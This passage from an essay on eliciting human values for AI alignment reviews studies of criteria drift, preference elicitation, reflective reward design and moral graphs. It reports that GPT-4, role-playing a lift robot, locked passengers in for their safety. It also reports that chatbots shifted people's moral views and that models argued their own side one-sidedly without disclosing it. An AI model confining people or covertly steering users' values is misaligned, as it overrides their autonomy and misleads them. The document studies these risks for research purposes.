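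A more serious objection is that people may approve a text without foreseeing what it will produce. It is easy to agree with an attractive principle, and the voters in Collective Constitutional AI saw only statements. One principle in the public constitution closely follows the first of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, that a robot may not injure a person or let one come to harm through inaction. In an experiment by He and colleagues, GPT-4 was given Asimov's three laws and played a robot operating a lift. A passenger told it that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple then got in and insisted on going to the lobby, GPT-4 shut the doors and locked them in for their own safety.

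This role-play used an old model that hadn't been trained on the public constitution, so it doesn't show what training on that constitution would do. But it does show how much a principle's wording leaves open to interpretation. After seeing the locked doors, some voters might want to change the principle, while others might keep it and say that the model had misread it. A developer would need to know which view voters held before deciding whether to rewrite the text or retrain the judge.

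## Does working back and forth between rules and cases do better than either alone?

Several research teams have built tools that let people move between general criteria and particular outputs, much as in reflective equilibrium. These tools help people find gaps in their rules. But most use a language model to guide the process, and the model may influence the views the developer wants to record.

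### Grading changes the criteria

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) gave nine software practitioners a tool for checking a language model's work. The model had to list up to three well-known people or things mentioned in each of 100 tweets, leaving out hashtags. Participants had up to 40 minutes to settle on criteria for a good answer, with suggestions from GPT-4, and they graded answers as good or bad along the way.

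At least five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded, adding new ones when they met a new kind of bad answer and reinterpreting old ones. Two first required everything on the list to be a proper noun, then decided that only most of it had to be. Another noticed that some answers dropped the # sign from "#Nike" but still listed Nike, and was no longer sure what the rule against hashtags meant, saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

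People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs changes the criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. They conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before seeing outputs. A study of nine volunteers working on one small task can't establish that for every rule, and some rules, such as never revealing a user's password, probably wouldn't drift much. Later tools have produced similar examples, also on a small scale. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), a participant who already had a criterion for blood loss added the patient's age after noticing that losing blood is more serious for a child. In *iRULER* (2026), people found logical flaws in their own rubrics when they applied them to real writing samples.

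Drift isn't always an improvement. The two participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have got used to a model that kept breaking it. A researcher could ask whether they would still accept the looser rule if another model always followed the strict one.

As their standards changed, several participants went back and changed earlier grades, while one twice marked an answer as bad only to stay consistent with previous grades. Changing standards also make it harder to tell whether a model has improved. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) therefore corrects for changes in people's standards before comparing their ratings of two batches of AI-generated ideas.

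### Letting a model ask the questions

A developer can have a language model ask people about gaps in their rules instead of waiting for them to notice the gaps themselves. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) call this generative active task elicitation, or GATE, in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They gave 388 people five minutes each to convey their preferences on one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept.

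Some people wrote a short paragraph. For the articles, others labelled examples from an existing collection. The rest either answered yes-or-no questions from GPT-4, answered open-ended questions from it, or judged cases it had made up. GPT-4 then used each person's responses to predict their judgments of new cases. Its score was the probability it gave to the person's actual answer, so if it put 80% on "yes" and the person said "no", it scored 0.2.

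GATE's questions beat the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons. Yes-or-no questions beat them on all three subjects, though the difference on the stolen bread question could have been due to chance. On the subject of articles, GATE also did better than labelled examples. People found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less demanding.

One exchange suggests why questions can help. GPT-4 described someone who steals bread from a large company to feed their family. The participant said they probably wouldn't object to that, but would if the theft were meant to get back at the company. The case brought out a rule about motive that the participant might not have thought to write down.

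GPT-4 predicted people's judgments about email addresses slightly worse when given their written paragraphs than when given no information. One person wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Li and colleagues counted the later judgment as the right answer, and in this case it probably was, since the person had presumably forgotten about universities. But like the food charity's accuracy test, this scoring counts the rule as wrong whenever it conflicts with a later judgment, so it can't show which answer people would endorse.

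### A conversation about respect

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, came closer to a real back-and-forth. In their first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo watched episodes from a simple game in which a blue agent collects apples and rubbish. The game's grid has four orchards, each owned by a different agent. Participants had to teach a system what it means for the blue agent to be respectful, in five steps:

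1. The system groups similar episodes and shows one from each group. The participant judges whether the blue agent was respectful and explains why.
2. A language model guesses which features the participant is relying on, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and suggests others to consider.
3. The participant explains why each feature does or doesn't matter. If their view has changed, they go back and revise their earlier judgments.
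4. The system picks an episode that it can't confidently classify, and the participant judges and explains that one too.
5. The language model uses the whole conversation to classify new episodes.

To save time, Blair and colleagues allowed only one round of revision, which seven of the 21 participants used. Participants then labelled 50 new episodes. The second study repeated this procedure with nine people and the Moral Machine's dilemmas about self-driving cars.

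| Method | Examples judged per person | Respect (21 people) | Car dilemmas (9 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with the reflective dialogue | 4 or 6 | 68% | 65% |
| Language model with examples and explanations only | 4 or 6 | 59% | 53% |
| Simple model trained on one person's labels | 30 | 59% | 79% |
| Simple model trained on everyone's labels | 30 | 48% | 77% |

The figures for respect are balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on respectful and disrespectful episodes, so guessing would score 50%. The dialogue scored 9 points higher than examples and explanations in the first study and 12 points higher in the second. The second study had only nine people, so its gain could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 points.

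The dialogue worked best where people disagreed most. Participants used 12 different features to judge respect, and only one pair of people relied on the same set, so a model trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing. In the car dilemmas, nearly everyone considered the number of casualties and the traffic rules, and a simple model with 30 labels beat the dialogue by 14 points. At the speed participants worked, providing those labels would take about seven minutes, compared with 18 for the average dialogue.

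However, the simple model received each car dilemma as 26 numbers describing the situation, an advantage it wouldn't have with AI replies. A model trained on one person's labels but given pictures instead of numbers scored only 67%. Nobody has a ready-made list of the features that matter in a reply about a café, so a dialogue may help more there.

The timing of the test matters more for reflective endorsement. Participants labelled the test cases soon after the dialogue, and Blair and colleagues scored both language-model methods against those labels. In interviews, several participants said the system's suggestions had led them to reconsider what respect means. If someone adopts a suggested feature and labels cases by it, a model given the conversation will predict those labels better than one without it. Some of the gain may therefore come from changing people's views rather than capturing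 them more accurately.

Such a change can be the purpose of reflection. Blair and colleagues would have needed to collect labels before the dialogue and again some days later to find out whether the change lasted.

### Which value is wiser?

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, used a language model to interview people about what matters in a particular situation. They recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three difficult questions that a user might ask ChatGPT, such as a request for advice from a Christian girl considering an abortion.

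Participants answered questions from GPT-4 about what ChatGPT should consider when it responds. If they answered with a slogan, the follow-up questions were about choices they had made themselves and what they had paid attention to. GPT-4 then turned the answers into a "values card", a short list of things to attend to, which participants could edit. Two people who both say "honesty" can end up with different cards, such as one about details that give a full picture and one about speaking from the heart when it feels risky. The café rater's card for frankness might list the problem that could cost the owner the most money, and any wording that would make the owner stop reading.

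Each participant then read three stories, written by GPT-4, about fictional people who moved from one value to another, and said whether each person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues count a new value as wiser if the person no longer needs the old one, because the new value clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it with other concerns. When most participants who judged a change thought it made the person wiser, the researchers linked the two values for the kind of situation in the story. The resulting network, called a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 links.

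They ranked the values with PageRank, which also counts indirect support. If voters think that B is wiser than A, and that C is wiser than B, then C gains from both results. For the abortion question, the top-ranked value was "informed autonomy", the one that people who had considered an abortion themselves expressed most often, although nobody had designated those people as experts.

Of the participants surveyed, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position, even if others had voted a different value wiser. Moral graph elicitation also scored higher than a repeat of the Collective Constitutional AI exercise on the survey questions the researchers compared.

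These figures show that people accepted the values cards and the ranking, but not that they would endorse the replies of a model trained on them. Klingefjord and colleagues hadn't yet trained such a model, and they acknowledge that they collected opinions only about the graph. The process goes from a case to a criterion, but it doesn't then show people what the criterion produces when applied to cases.

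People can rate a process very differently from its output. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study called the automatic suggestion of criteria "sweet", but gave the lowest possible rating, 1 out of 7, when asked whether the resulting checks matched their own grades. That participant could compare the checks with answers they had graded. In the CoVal study, too, criteria that people had themselves rated were a weak predictor of how the crowd ranked the original replies.

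When participants chose which values were wise to apply to their question, they picked cards written for other questions about as often as cards written for their own (38.3% against 38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise, but it could also mean that the cards sound good in almost any situation.

The stories are also a weakness. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change sound like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues say they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Researchers could test this by showing another group the same change in reverse. If most of that group also think the person became wiser, the votes reflect the storytelling more than the values.

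### Can the interviewer plant the answer?

Language models can change people's moral views when instructed to. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments. Their judgments shifted as intended, and the effect was larger two weeks later. Conversations with a control chatbot had no effect, yet people found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports that models built around a moral theory moved users towards that theory by about 0.7 standard deviations.

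An interviewer that only helps people think still decides what to bring up. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 Americans to write advice for people with real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when their partner likes where they live. Before advising on one dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The models were instructed to support participants' reasoning without recommending anything or advocating any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written list of considerations instead.

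Participants who had talked to a model then gave more weight to personal interests, relative to social ones, on a standard values questionnaire. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, and it had almost disappeared by the next task, which involved no AI. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than reading the list, so Rahman and colleagues can't tell how much of the shift came from the models rather than the extra time to think. Participants' opinions of the models didn't predict who shifted, so a developer can't detect this influence by asking raters whether they liked the interviewer.

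Other evidence suggests that ordinary conversations do little to change people's judgments. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), discussing an issue with a chatbot moved people's opinions by only 0.12 points more on a five-point scale than reading fixed statements did, a difference that could be due to chance. The chatbot's position moved a long way towards the person's. Li and colleagues found no sign that answering GPT-4's questions had changed people's later judgments, but they compared whole groups, so changes in opposite directions would have cancelled out. In *MM-SCALE* (2026), a system asked raters to reconfirm a moral rating whenever a model's rating differed from theirs by at least one point out of five. The raters changed only 366 of 5,284 ratings (6.9%).

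The risk also depends on which model does the interviewing. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) made six models take sides on 220 contested questions, then tested how they responded to users who leaned either way. When the user disagreed with the model's own side, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the user agreed. In 85% of the critical replies, the model didn't disclose that it had its own view. On public policy, three of the models mostly went along with the user, one pushed its own view, and two usually avoided a verdict. All six pushed their own views hardest on moral questions.

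A neutral interviewer probably changes most people's views only slightly, but a developer shouldn't assume that an interviewer is neutral. An interviewer that agrees with everything the rater says is also a poor guide to reflection, because it never gives the rater a reason to reconsider.

Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring people's values before the conversation, eliciting them independently, or measuring them again after a delay. Measuring again after a delay would detect a temporary shift like the one they found, but not one that grows over two weeks. Developers could also assign raters to interviewer models at random. If 70% of the raters interviewed by one model keep the frankness rule and only 45% of those interviewed by another do, the choice of interviewer accounts for the 25-point difference. Random assignment would not detect a bias that all the models share, and all three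 models in Rahman and colleagues' study moved people in the same direction. Another group of raters should therefore spend the same amount of time on a fixed list of questions, with no model involved.

Wide reflective equilibrium requires people to consider arguments that are new to them, so a model's suggestion isn't suspect merely because the rater didn't think of it first. A rater who had never thought about contempt may sincerely adopt a clause against it. The rater should also hear the best case against the clause. Models can supply one, since all six in Pradhan and colleagues' study produced arguments for either side at nearly full strength when asked to.

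### A procedure for conflict cases

Raters have limited time, and most of their choices will agree with their rules. *Botender* (2025), which describes a tool for communities that design their own chatbots, notes that the most useful cases for refining principles are often those where people's judgments conflict with a principle or with each other. A developer could find such cases and return them to the rater as follows:

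1. The rater writes rules, with reasons, in their own words. They then judge 200 pairs of replies, picking the better one and marking whether each is acceptable. No model comments at this stage.
2. At least two AI judges apply the rules to the same pairs. If the judges disagree, the developer asks the rater what the rule means before counting a conflict.
3. A few days later, the rater judges the conflict cases again, mixed with some of the other pairs. The replies swap sides, and nothing on the screen reveals the earlier choice.
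4. For each conflict that recurs, the rater sees the rule next to both replies and explains why the rule favours the other one. They can amend the rule, change the choice, do both, write a better reply, or leave the conflict as it is. Half of the raters see the option to change the rule first, and the rest see the option to change the choice first.
5. If the rater amends a rule, the developer finds new pairs on which the old and new wordings disagree, and the rater judges those.
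6. A week later, with no model guiding them, the rater compares unlabelled replies to new prompts. Some follow the original rules, some the amended rules, and some come from a model trained on the rater's choices. The rater decides which should answer future users.

The rater in the earlier example wavers 14% of the time and so produces about 50 conflicts. The third step would cut these to the 25 or so that recur, and in 22 of those the rule really does conflict with the rater's usual choice. About four real conflicts would be lost because the rater wavered the second time. Reviewing the remaining 25 at three minutes each would take an hour and a quarter. That is too long for every rater, so a developer might use the full procedure with a sample of them and start with the cases where a bad reply would do the most harm.

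The fifth step is needed because an amended rule will fit the case that prompted it. Suppose the café rater adds "unless it would sound contemptuous" to the frankness rule. New pairs might include a reply that never mentions the twelve seats, and an AI judge might allow this because any mention could sound contemptuous. The rater might then write that the AI should state the most serious problem in the first few sentences and criticise the plan, not the person.

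The developer can then give the amended rules to an AI judge and train the reward model on the choices the rater kept. Conflicts the rater left open shouldn't count as support for either side. Because raters' criteria drift, the rules may never be final, but the developer can stop when several new batches of cases produce no amendments. If the rater keeps adding and removing the same clause, they probably have no settled view on that point, and more rounds would only reflect whichever case they saw last.
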